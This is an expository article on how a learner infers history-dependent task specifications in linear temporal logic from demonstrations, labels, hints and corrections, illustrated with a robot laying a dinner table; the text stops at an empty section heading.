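# Learning history-dependent task specifications by questioning and correcting: how a learner asks, acts and is misled

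## Tasks that depend on history, and the questions a learner can ask about them

Success in a history-dependent task depends on what happened along the way, and in what order, as well as on the final state. Assembling furniture and laying a table are everyday examples. A robot or program that does such a task for someone needs a rule that separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. Computer scientists have been able to write such rules in linear temporal logic since Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977, but few people outside the field can write in it. Much research therefore goes into systems that work out the rule by questioning the person who has it in mind.

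*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) shows the difficulty with a small example. A robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate on a dinner table, one at a time. It considers two rules. Under the first, φ1, it must never place the fork, must eventually place the bowl, and must not place the bowl until the plate is there. The second, φ2, is the same without the last condition.

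Someone who sees only the final table, with a plate, a bowl and no fork, cannot tell whether the robot kept the order rule, because placing the plate and bowl in either order gives the same result. One bit of memory is enough to distinguish the two orders. It starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if the bowl is placed while the plate is missing. If nobody lifts an object after it is placed (an instruction Shah and colleagues gave participants in their user study), the execution satisfies φ1 exactly when the bowl is on the table at the end, the fork is not, and the bit is still 0.

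### Traces and formulas

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the world at one moment. The example has three, *Fork*, *Bowl* and *Plate*, each true while that object is in its proper place. A trace is a record of one run as a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions true at that step. The good run's trace is ∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Bowl}, and the bad run's is ∅, {Bowl}, {Bowl, Plate}.

What counts as a step is a convention. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start a new step whenever a proposition's truth value changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative. In the dinner-table example, the first step is the empty table, and each object placed starts a new step.

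A specification is a rule that accepts some traces and rejects the others. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules with operators that refer to later steps. Its original version concerns infinite traces. Meals get served, so the version that matters here is LTLf, for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out precisely. Its operators have these meanings at step *i* of a trace:

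- X φ ("next") holds if there is a step *i*+1 and φ holds there. X Plate is true at the start of the good run and false at the start of the bad one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at step *i* or at some later step. F Bowl is true of both runs.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at step *i* and at every later step up to the last. G ¬Fork, "always no fork", is true of both runs.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*. ¬Bowl U Plate is true of the good run and false of the bad one, where the bowl is already there a step before the plate.

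The two candidate rules are then

φ1 = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate)

φ2 = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl

"Until" is stronger than it sounds in English: the plate has to arrive at some point. So φ1 rejects a run in which the robot places the bowl and nothing else, and φ2 accepts it. Every trace that satisfies φ1 also satisfies φ2, and the converse fails. (The text of the 2020 paper has this implication the wrong way round.)

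At the last step of a trace, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. *DeepDFA* (2026) therefore also lists a "weak next", defined as ¬X¬φ, which is true there. Some other formulas change meaning on finite traces. Over infinite traces, G F Bowl means that the bowl keeps coming back to the table, and F G Bowl means that it eventually stays there forever. Over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that the bowl is on the table at the last step. The late visitor can check this condition, but it does not constrain the order of events.

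### From a formula to an automaton

Progression is a way of checking a formula while the execution is still going on. After each step one rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. For "until" the rule, as Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, state it, is

prog(φ U ψ, a) = prog(ψ, a) ∨ (prog(φ, a) ∧ φ U ψ)

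where *a* is the set of propositions true at the current step. Apply this to ¬Bowl U Plate. If neither object is on the table, the formula comes back unchanged. If the plate is there, it becomes true, and if the bowl is there without the plate, it becomes false. One further convention covers the moment when the trace runs out: a leftover F Bowl then counts as failed, and a leftover G ¬Fork as satisfied.

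Rewriting the whole of φ1 yields only four formulas, each of which can serve as a state of a machine. While the table is empty, the formula stays φ1. Once the plate is down, it becomes G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, which is φ2. Once the bowl is down too, only G ¬Fork remains. Any mistake along the way gives false. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) likewise compares progression to an automaton that reads a trace one step at a time.

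The machine is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of an alphabet (here the eight possible sets of true propositions), a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that fixes the next state from the current state and the current step, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. This is the one for φ1:

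| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Table empty | Plate only | Bowl only | Plate and bowl | Fork present | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | φ1 | start | plated | broken | done | broken | no |
| plated | φ2 | plated | plated | done | done | broken | no |
| done | G ¬Fork | done | done | done | done | broken | yes |
| broken | false | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | no |

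The good run passes through "start", "plated" and "done". The bad run enters "broken" as soon as the bowl lands and stays there. Deleting the first row and starting in "plated" gives the automaton for φ2.

Distinguishing four states takes two bits, one more than the late visitor needed. The visitor could see the table and knew that objects stay put. The automaton can use only its own state and the current step, so it also has to record that the bowl has been there and the fork has not.

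Automata can express more than LTLf. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a two-state automaton recognises the traces of even length, but no LTLf formula does. Some methods therefore learn an automaton directly instead of a formula.

### Rewards with a memory

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for stopping work if its whole run satisfied φ1, and 0 otherwise. With the same plate and bowl on the table, stopping can earn 1 after one history and 0 after another, so the reward can't be a function of only the table's current state and the action.

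*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) solves this with a finite automaton that emits rewards. A reward machine has states and transitions like a DFA, and attaches a reward function to each non-terminal state. For φ1, we can reuse the four states above, attaching to "done" a function that gives 1 for stopping and to the other states a function that always gives zero. The reward is still non-Markovian in the table alone, but it is Markovian in the table and machine state together, so ordinary algorithms work on the combined state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's purpose as holding just enough memory to restore the Markov property. Because that memory is finite, a reward machine can't represent a task that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the robot has visited a place.

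### Why demonstrations leave the order open

Tumova and colleagues distinguish two main ways to obtain a specification. A person can state it, as a formula or through an easier-to-use interface that maps onto one, or a system can learn it from examples of good and possibly bad behaviour. When a system learns the specification, the teacher is the person who knows the task and the learner is the system that tries to infer it. Knowing the task means being able to recognise a good execution, which requires much less than writing the formula. The target is the specification the teacher has in mind, and a candidate is any specification the learner still considers possible.

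The oldest way to teach is to demonstrate. The teacher lays the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork in the drawer. What has the learner found out? Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build their candidates from three kinds of clause: something always holds, something eventually happens, or one thing does not happen until another has. φ1 contains one of each. Six clauses of these kinds are true of the demonstration:

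G ¬Fork, F Bowl, F Plate, ¬Bowl U Plate, ¬Fork U Plate, ¬Fork U Bowl

Any subset of the six clauses gives a formula that fits. There are 64 such formulas, but some are equivalent, so they express 20 different rules. The strictest rule is φ1, which implies all six clauses, and the loosest is the empty subset, which accepts every trace. φ2 lies between them.

More demonstrations of the same kind remove none of the 20, however many the teacher gives. A demonstration with the bowl first would eliminate φ1, but a teacher who has φ2 in mind and puts plates down first out of habit will never give one. If the target is φ1, no correct demonstration can eliminate φ2, because φ2 accepts every run that φ1 accepts. To eliminate φ2, the learner would have to see a run that the teacher rejects.

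A learner that has only demonstrations must therefore break the tie by some rule of its own. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call learning from positive examples alone ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits any set of them is "true". One remedy they describe is to consider only formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples, and to choose one if none of the others is more specific. This rule favours φ1, whether or not the teacher cares about order.

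The scoring rule in the 2021 paper also favors formulas with more clauses. With each demonstration, every additional clause doubles the odds of a formula that fits. φ1 has three clauses and φ2 has two, so ten identical demonstrations multiply the odds for φ1 by 1,024, although the last nine show nothing new. In their 2020 work on the dinner table, Shah and colleagues suspect that this effect caused the confident but wrong beliefs their system formed from demonstrations alone.

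Stronger assumptions about the teacher help, up to a point. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) proves that the set of fitting formulas can only shrink or stay the same as the assumption about a demonstration strengthens from obeying the rule, to being close to optimal, to being optimal. In the plate-and-bowl example, assuming optimality rules out φ2, because φ2 makes the plate optional and a teacher who wasted no movement would not have touched it. This shows that the plate matters, but it cannot show that the order does. The rule "plate and bowl, in any order, and no fork" still fits, because plate-first and bowl-first take the same two movements.

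The environment can also hide the order rule. Suppose the plate is stacked on top of the bowl, so the robot has to lay the plate before it can reach the bowl. Then φ1 and φ2 agree on every execution that can occur, and Roy and Huang would call them equivalent relative to that environment. They can differ only if someone rearranges the cupboard. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about memoryless rewards: even unlimited feedback in a single environment can be consistent with several reward functions.

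### What else a person can supply

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations and other kinds of evidence as choices that a person makes from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two executions, and a demonstration is a choice among all of them. A demonstration of plate-then-bowl therefore means that no other execution is better, but bowl-then-plate could be equally good, which is the ambiguity described above.

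The table sets out five kinds of input that can narrow the gap. The last column assumes that the target is φ1.

| Input | What it asks of the person | What it tells the learner | On the dinner table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Watch one execution and judge it acceptable or not | Which side of the line this trace falls on | "No" to bowl-then-plate eliminates φ2 |
| Comparison | Watch two executions and pick the better one, or call a tie | Their relative standing | Plate-first beats bowl-first, which φ2 would rate equal |
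| Counterexample | Examine a whole candidate, decide whether it is exactly right, and if not produce a trace it gets wrong | A trace that is certain to refute the current candidate | Given φ2, the teacher produces bowl-then-plate |
| Hint | Put one requirement into words | A property of every acceptable trace, though perhaps not the whole rule | "The plate goes down before the bowl" |
| Correction | Step in and replace part of what the robot did | That the new version is better, and where the old one went wrong | The teacher takes the bowl away and hands over the plate |

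A label answers the question of whether an item is in the set, which Angluin (1988) named a membership query in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The answer carries one bit and no reason, but the teacher can give it without looking at a formula.

The answer to a preference query is a comparison between two executions. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses such queries to learn reward machines. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note the common assumption that people find relative judgments easier than absolute scores. If one execution is better than another only when the first is acceptable and the second is not, a strict preference reveals both labels. A tie reveals neither, since both executions may be acceptable or both unacceptable. People also prefer executions for reasons outside the specification, such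 as a neater arrangement.

Counterexamples are the most demanding item in the table for a teacher to provide. They come in reply to an equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete candidate and asks whether it is exactly the target. A teacher who receives φ2 has to notice that a clause is missing and construct a run that exposes the gap. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer such questions correctly. Roy and Huang leave them out of their method for the same reason and ask for labels and hints instead.

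Their hints come at two levels. The teacher first picks a type of complaint, for instance that something happens in the wrong order or that something required is missing, and then names the events involved. A correct hint is a formula that every acceptable trace satisfies. "The plate goes down before the bowl" becomes ¬Bowl U Plate, which doesn't constrain the fork. A person or program has to translate the hint into a formula, and a mistake in the translation can lead the learner to search for the wrong formulas.

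Metz and colleagues and Larian and colleagues define corrections in nearly the same way. The person turns an existing execution into a better one, and the learner treats the pair as a comparison. Because the two versions share most of their steps, the fault must lie in the part that changed. But the learner isn't told why the person made the change. A teacher who swaps the bowl for the plate may be enforcing a required sequence, or may just want the plate on the table and have picked it up because it was closer.

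All of these inputs depend on the person's judgment, which can be wrong or inconsistent. How much a label tells the robot also depends on the execution being judged. If the robot lays the plate and then the bowl and asks whether that was acceptable, φ1 and φ2 both predict "yes", so the answer doesn't help distinguish them. If it lays the bowl first, they predict different answers, so the teacher's yes or no eliminates one of them.

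## Finding an execution on which two candidate specifications disagree

When the only candidates are φ1 and φ2, a person can find a run that separates them, such as bowl-then-plate, by reading the formulas. A learner that considers every formula up to a moderate size has millions of candidates, many of them the same rule written differently, so it needs a procedure such as Roy and Huang's.

### The version space

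The version space is the set of all candidates that agree with every answer so far. After the single plate-then-bowl demonstration, it contains the 20 rules counted earlier. Of these, 13 accept the bowl-first run and 7 reject it, so a "yes" from the teacher leaves 13 rules and a "no" leaves 7. A run that stops with only the bowl on the table splits the 20 less evenly, with 5 accepting it and 15 rejecting it.

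Those 20 rules came from a short list of clause types. Full LTLf has infinitely many formulas, and without some limit on them, no finite number of labelled traces can identify some very simple targets. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The target is F(A ∧ B), which means that A and B hold together at some step. The rival is F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(A ∧ …))), with A and B alternating for many layers. If A and B ever hold together, that one step satisfies every layer of the rival, because F ("eventually") includes the present. If they never do, each layer needs a later step than the one before, so a trace of ten steps can't satisfy eleven layers. For any finite list of labelled traces, then, a rival with more layers than the longest trace has steps agrees with the target on all of them. If the number of layers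 is capped, a single rejected trace that alternates A and B for long enough rules out all these rivals.

Roy and Huang cap the size and temporal depth of a formula. Size is the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, counting a negated proposition such as ¬Fork as one node. Temporal depth is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. As written above, φ1 has size 9, φ2 has size 5, and both have depth 1.

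### The procedure

1. The teacher labels a small starting sample of traces, ten in most of the experiments.
2. The learner enumerates formulas, smallest first, and puts those that agree with all the labels into the version space. The smallest of them becomes the hypothesis.
3. It picks another formula from the version space as a rival.
4. It searches for a distinguishing trace, one that the hypothesis accepts and the rival rejects, or the reverse. If there is none, the two are the same rule, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
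5. If there is one, the teacher labels it. If the label refutes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place. The learner then deletes every formula in the version space that disagrees with the label.
6. When a full pass over the rivals produces no question, the learner adds the formulas of the next size and continues, up to the size limit.
7. It tests the final hypothesis on fresh random traces.

The enumeration starts from the propositions and their negations and combines smaller formulas with X, F, G, U, "and", "or" and "implies". It skips some obvious repetitions, such as F F φ, which means the same as F φ. But it must keep small formulas that disagree with the labels, because they may be useful parts of larger ones. Memory therefore grows with the number of formulas generated, even if few of them fit the labels.

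### Two ways to search for the trace

One way to find a distinguishing trace is to run the two formulas' DFAs side by side on the same input. Each state of the combined machine is a pair, one state from each DFA, and a pair is accepting when exactly one of its members is. This product automaton accepts exactly the traces on which the formulas disagree, a set called the symmetric difference of the two languages. If no path leads from the start state to an accepting pair, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the labels along any such path form a distinguishing trace.

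For the dinner table, the DFA for φ2 is the DFA for φ1 with "plated" as its start state, so the product starts in the pair (start, plated). Steps with an empty table leave it there. A step with the plate on the table, or with a fork, brings both DFAs to the same state, after which they can never disagree. Only a step with the bowl alone makes them disagree, because it sends the DFA for φ1 to "broken" and the DFA for φ2 to "done". They then disagree until a fork appears. The distinguishing traces are therefore exactly those that begin with any number of empty-table steps, then have a step with the bowl alone, and never contain the fork.

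Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) build similar difference automata in *NeuroSTAR* to compare formulas written by language models. Language models, rather than a person, then judge the resulting traces.

Roy and Huang's default method gets the same answer without building the automata first. It starts from the pair of formulas and progresses both through every possible first step, then every possible second step, and so on. At each pair it checks whether the two formulas would evaluate differently if the trace ended there, and it stops at the first pair where they do. The search is breadth-first, so the trace it returns is as short as possible. The search drops any pair whose formulas have become identical and never expands the same pair twice. The learner keeps the progressed formulas in a normal form, so only finitely many can arise and the search must end. In the worst case the number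 of pairs is doubly exponential in the combined size of the formulas, but the search builds only the pairs it reaches.

Their worked example compares a U b with F b. Both fail on the empty trace, so the search has to take a step, and there are four possibilities:

- If b holds, with or without a, both formulas become true. They are now identical, and the search abandons this branch. That covers two of the four.
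- If only a holds, both formulas come back unchanged, which is a pair the search has already seen.
- If neither holds, a U b becomes false and F b stays as it was. The two still agree if the trace ends here, since an unfulfilled F b counts as failed.

One more step in which b holds turns the last of these pairs into (false, true), and the search returns the trace ∅, {b}. The teacher has to say whether it is acceptable for b to hold after a step in which neither a nor b held.

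In practice, the learner first searches a fixed pool of up to 5,000 short traces and takes the first on which the formulas differ. With three propositions, the pool contains every trace of at most four steps. Most comparisons end with this search, which is why replacing progression with automata made little difference in the experiments. The questions and final formulas were identical in all 100 runs, and the runs took at most 13% longer.

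The shortest trace that separates two specifications is quick to read, but it may not test the point in dispute. For φ1 and φ2, it is {Bowl}, a single step with only the bowl on the table. A teacher who rejects it may be thinking of the missing plate rather than the order, so the answer doesn't rule out "plate and bowl, in any order, and no fork". The learner also has to compare φ1 with that rule, and only that comparison requires a trace such as {Bowl}, {Bowl, Plate}. Some separating traces would also be hard for a person to judge. G F a and F G a are both among Roy and Huang's test targets, and under their definitions the two differ only on the empty trace, an execution with no steps.

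### A run with a delivery robot

Roy and Huang follow one run from start to finish. A robot picks things up and delivers them, and the target is

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

A delivery must follow every pickup at a later step, with no other pickup in between. The simulated teacher accepts {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, where both events occur in the same step. It also gives one hint, that a delivery should come after a pickup.

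Partway through the run, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery follow each pickup, and the rival happens to be the target. The learner asks about the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The hypothesis accepts it because a delivery comes after both pickups. The target rejects it because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. No shorter trace separates these two formulas. The teacher says no, and the rival becomes the hypothesis. The learner stops once every formula in the version space agrees with the hypothesis, which takes 16 labels, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

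### Why the learner ends with the right rule

Roy and Huang prove that if the formulas in the searched class fall into N equivalence classes, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the starting sample and ends with a formula equivalent to the target.

The labels come from the target, so no label removes the target's class. Each question is about a trace on which the hypothesis and a rival disagree, so either answer removes the whole class of one or the other. Only N − 1 classes can be removed, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. It stops only when every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis. The target is one of those formulas, so the hypothesis is equivalent to the target.

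This argument holds only if the target is in the searched class, every label is correct, and the trace search finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. The learner must also compare the hypothesis with every rival before stopping.

The bound greatly overestimates how many questions a run will take. It allows 19 questions for the 20 dinner-table rules, but the bowl-first question alone removes either 7 or 13 of them, and five questions would be enough if each could split the remaining rules in half.

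### Executions that cannot happen

So far the learner could ask about any sequence of steps, including ones in which a bowl appears from nowhere. Roy and Huang also run it inside an environment, modeled as a finite map of states and the actions that lead from one to another. The search then tracks the environment's state along with the two progressed formulas, and takes only steps that the environment allows. If the dinner table starts empty, the learner can no longer ask about {Bowl} to distinguish φ1 from φ2, and the shortest possible question becomes ∅, {Bowl}.

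The same proof works with equivalence relative to the environment in place of ordinary equivalence. The number of classes never increases and often falls, so the bound on questions stays the same or improves, but the guarantee covers only this environment. In a taxi simulation, for example, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is eventually in the taxi and later delivered" are equivalent because the simulated passenger can't arrive any other way, so the learner may return either.

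Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, had found the same effect with a learner that received fixed examples. The task was to recognise an agent that ships five orders in a particular sequence. The formulas the learner returned mostly had size 3 and described some simpler feature instead of the sequence. Given how the domain worked, that feature was enough to tell the agents apart.

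A search that covers all the feasible traces in an environment can determine whether two formulas are equivalent there. If the learner only samples traces and finds no disagreement, the formulas may still disagree on a trace it didn't sample.

### Results with a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets. Twenty were formulas of size 2 to 7 over three propositions, where the learner could ask about any trace. The other 16 were tasks in four small simulated environments: an office with coffee, mail and plants; the taxi; and two layouts in which an agent needs a key to get through a door. The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula on each trace. Each version of the learner ran on every target with five random seeds, for a total of 100 runs on free traces and 80 in environments.

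The "exhaustive" learner, which compared its hypothesis with every rival, identified the target in all 180 runs, or, in environments, a specification equivalent to it there. It needed an average of 16.2 labels on free traces and 12.5 in environments, both including the starting sample of ten. The environment totals ranged from 5 to 21. A total below ten presumably means that some of the random starting runs were identical and counted once. If so, subtracting ten from the average, as Roy and Huang do to get 2.5 further questions, understates how many the learner asked.

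On free traces, the number of labels rose from 10.6 for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7, where the learner generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Repeatedly halving that many formulas until one is left takes 22 answers. The learner seems close to ideal, though somewhat less so than this comparison suggests, because many of the formulas are equivalent and a perfect questioner would need fewer answers.

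Roy and Huang also tried stopping early. In the "top-3" version, the learner compares its hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round, and gives up when none of them leads to a question. The result then depends heavily on how it ranks them:

| Which rivals come first | Free traces: top-3 successes (of 100) | Free traces: labels, exhaustive | Environments: top-3 successes (of 80) | Environments: labels, exhaustive |
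|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest formulas | 92 | 16.2 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Closest to the hypothesis in behaviour | 64 | 15.9 | 40 | 12.2 |
| Farthest from it in behaviour | 100 | 16.1 | 41 | 12.5 |
| Those whose trace splits the version space most evenly | 100 | 15.7 | 64 | 12.4 |

A learner can stop too soon if it compares the closest rivals first because they seem the hardest to tell apart from the hypothesis. The closest rivals are often the hypothesis itself written differently, and three of those in a row produce no question, so the learner stops. The problem is worse in environments, where many more formulas are equivalent. An exhaustive run found about 300 rivals equivalent to the hypothesis in an environment, against 12 to 20 on free traces. In the office environment, the top-3 version that compared the smallest formulas first succeeded in only 5 of 35 runs.

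The exhaustive version is the better choice at these sizes. It needed at most 2.5 more labels on average on free traces and 3.8 more in environments, and it took hardly any extra computing time. When the learner compares everything, the ranking barely affects the number of questions.

### What random tests miss

The learner's last step is a check on the hypothesis, which matters most when it has stopped early. It draws P new traces at random and has the teacher label them. If all P labels match the hypothesis, then with confidence 1 − δ the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction

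ln(1/δ) / P

of traces from the same random source. Theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". To see where it comes from, suppose the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of traces. One random test misses the error with probability less than 1 − ε, and P independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^P, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. With δ = 0.05, 60 tests bound the error at 5% and 300 tests at 1%. The learner must settle on the hypothesis before it draws the tests.

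Roy and Huang applied the check to the top-3 runs, which contained real failures. On free traces, it caught 38 of 44 wrong hypotheses within 30 tests and all 44 within 60. In environments, it caught 3 of 135 within 60 tests and 21 within 300. Those 21 included all 15 failures in the key-and-door layouts and 6 of the 105 in the office, but none of the 15 in the taxi.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the wrong hypotheses that passed disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, well below the 1% bound. But random runs rarely include the executions that matter to the person. An agent that takes about ten random steps in an office of 108 squares will seldom fetch coffee and then deliver it, so a rule that rejected every execution would pass almost every test. Passing random tests is therefore a poor substitute for a systematic search for disagreements when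 the learner can do one.

### Enumerating formulas or solving for them

Earlier learners mostly left the search for a formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a propositional formula. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) write one propositional formula for each size n, which has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits the labelled traces. One part describes the LTL formula's syntax by specifying the operator at each node and that node's children. The other part determines whether each subformula holds at each position of each trace. The solver tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first solution it finds gives a smallest LTL formula that fits.

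Camacho and McIlraith built an active learner for LTLf on a similar encoding. It asks the teacher an equivalence query about the smallest formula that fits its examples, adds any counterexample to those examples, and solves again. In their experiments, the teacher was a program that searched breadth-first through an automaton for the difference between the proposed formula and the target. Roy and Huang's learner does something close to this with two candidates. But only a teacher who already has the target as a formula can run Camacho and McIlraith's search. When the search compares two candidates instead, the learner can run it, and the person only has to look at the trace it finds.

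Camacho and McIlraith noted that traces on which two candidates disagree are informative, but left efficient active learning for later work. They also showed that the number of queries needed is at most exponential in the size of the formula, compared with a doubly exponential bound for learning the corresponding DFA. In their tests, the number of examples grew only linearly with formula size. Computation was the bottleneck, and it became much heavier above size 8.

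Linard and Tumova (2020), in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied active learning to a logic for continuous signals, such as a robot's position over time. Their learner queries the system it is trying to model. According to Roy and Huang, it also relies on equivalence queries, and its convergence is supported by experiments but not proved.

A SAT solver is good at finding one smallest formula but bad at listing all the formulas that fit, which the exhaustive procedure needs. The same formula has many encodings, one for each way of numbering its nodes, and the solver has to exclude them one at a time. When Roy and Huang replaced their learner's version space with a SAT-based one, runs on targets of size 7 took 22.4 seconds instead of 8.8. With the size limit raised to 9, only 2 of 8 runs finished within ten minutes, and with a limit of 10 none did. In all 16 of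 these runs, the learner already had the right answer and was using its time to exclude duplicate encodings.

Enumeration is limited by memory. On free traces, the learner generated about 1,000 formulas with a size limit of 4, 56,000 with a limit of 6 and 3.9 million with a limit of 8. One run with a limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, while the SAT version used about 0.6 gigabytes.

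Faster programs exist for finding a formula from fixed examples. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) names two as the state of the art, a combinatorial search called Scarlet and an algorithm that runs on graphics processors. For both, Neider and Roy list only the guarantee that the returned formula is correct for the examples. Neither program is guaranteed to find the smallest such formula, let alone every such formula, so neither can simply replace the version space.

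### How far the results carry

In each run of the experiments, the size limit was the target's size plus one, which nobody would know in practice. Fortin and colleagues make a similar assumption for one of their results on learning from membership queries in polynomial time, where the learner receives the target's size in advance. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the learner can finish with a smaller formula that happens to agree with every label, but a limit that is too high makes the learner run out of memory. φ1, a simple rule about a plate, a bowl and a fork, has size 9, which is already larger than any target in the tests.

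The learner has also not been tested with people. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels for future work, and their simulated teacher answered every question correctly, including the one about the empty trace. Sixteen yes-or-no questions would be a small burden for a person, but the filter keeps only formulas that agree with every answer, so one wrong answer would permanently remove the target from the version space.

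## Acting when several specifications are still possible

A robot may have to lay the table before anyone has answered enough questions to narrow the candidates to a single rule. If φ1 and φ2 are both still in the version space, the robot can't tell from it which is likelier, or how to act when either might be right. The robot can instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the candidates, and plan against the whole distribution. With a belief, a formula that contradicts one label also keeps a small probability and can recover later, whereas a filter would discard it.

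### From labelled traces to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the update: multiply each formula's old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence under that formula, then rescale so that everything sums to 1. The hard part is the likelihood. How probable a trace is under a given rule depends on the teacher's habits and on how the environment works, and the learner usually knows neither. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, proposed a stand-in that depends only on N, the number of clauses that a formula joins with "and". That version handled accepted traces only. In their 2021 paper, Shah and colleagues extended it to rejected ones. A formula's weight for one labelled trace is

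- 2^N if the teacher accepted the trace and the formula accepts it too,
- 2^N / (2^N − 1) if the teacher rejected the trace and the formula rejects it too,
- ε, a small number, if the formula contradicts the label.

Only the ratios between formulas matter. φ1 has three clauses and φ2 has two, and in their dinner-table example Shah and colleagues give them prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the teacher accepts one plate-then-bowl run. The new probability of φ1 is

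(0.3 × 8) / (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4) = 2.4 / 5.2 ≈ 0.46

The table compares this with three other labels, each applied to the same priors.

| Labelled run | Weight of φ1 | Weight of φ2 | New probability of φ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl: accepted | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Any run with the fork: rejected | 8/7 | 4/3 | 0.27 |
| Bowl, then plate: rejected | 8/7 | ε | close to 1 |
| Bowl, then plate: accepted | ε | 4 | close to 0 |

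Labels on the bowl-first run nearly settle which formula is correct, as expected for a trace that distinguishes the two. Surprisingly, the belief also changes in the other two rows, even though both formulas predict those labels correctly.

### The size principle

It moves because of an assumption about how examples arise. Each of N clauses can be true or false of a trace, which makes 2^N combinations, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. If all combinations are equally likely, the formula accepts a fraction 1/2^N of traces. A teacher who draws at random from the acceptable traces is then 2^N times as likely to pick any given one as a teacher who draws from all traces. The same argument applied to the remaining fraction gives the weight for a rejected trace. This is an instance of the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.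 When two hypotheses both fit an example, the example favors the one that allows fewer possibilities. A teacher with φ2 in mind could have started with the bowl or left out the plate, so the fact that they did neither is mild evidence for φ1.

Counting clauses only roughly measures how much a formula allows. A robot that can place each of three objects at most once, and stop at any point, has 16 possible runs. φ1 accepts one of them and φ2 accepts three. Counting runs would therefore triple the odds of φ1, whereas counting clauses doubles them, and its updated probability would be 0.56 instead of 0.46. The weight also depends on how the rule is written. Adding the redundant clause F Plate to φ1 does not change which runs it accepts, but it raises N to 4 and doubles the weight.

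A more serious problem is that people do not choose their demonstrations at random, so repeating a habit inflates the belief in φ1. A second identical demonstration already raises it from 0.46 to 0.63.

The principle can still work better than a likelihood that ignores N and gives every formula the same weight for agreeing with a demonstration. Shah and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where an agent visited four waypoints in a fixed order. The plain likelihood left most of the belief on simple formulas that captured little of the task, while the 2^N version came closer to the full rule. That rule was strict, which suits a method that favours strict formulas. But the 2021 paper also includes a task with five waypoints in any order, and after ten or more demonstrations Shah and colleagues found that the correct, unordered rule was the most probable. Presumably the simulated agent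 varied its route enough to rule out the spurious orders.

People vary their demonstrations less. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations of laying a real table with eight pieces. Under one of the two priors tested, which favoured long sequences, the top formula included an unintended requirement that the fork be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke it. Shah and colleagues had chosen ε so that one contradicting demonstration would cancel about four supporting ones, so the four exceptions cancelled only about 16 of the other 67, far too few to eliminate the requirement.

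A belief can also start from language. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps several parses of an instruction such as "reach B or reach C while avoiding A". In one reading the robot must avoid A only on the way to C, and in another it must avoid A throughout. Each reading becomes a formula with a score, and dividing each score by the total gives a probability. These probabilities measure how well the parser supports each reading, so a planner that treats them as the chance that the person meant that reading is making a further assumption.

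### Four ways to satisfy a belief

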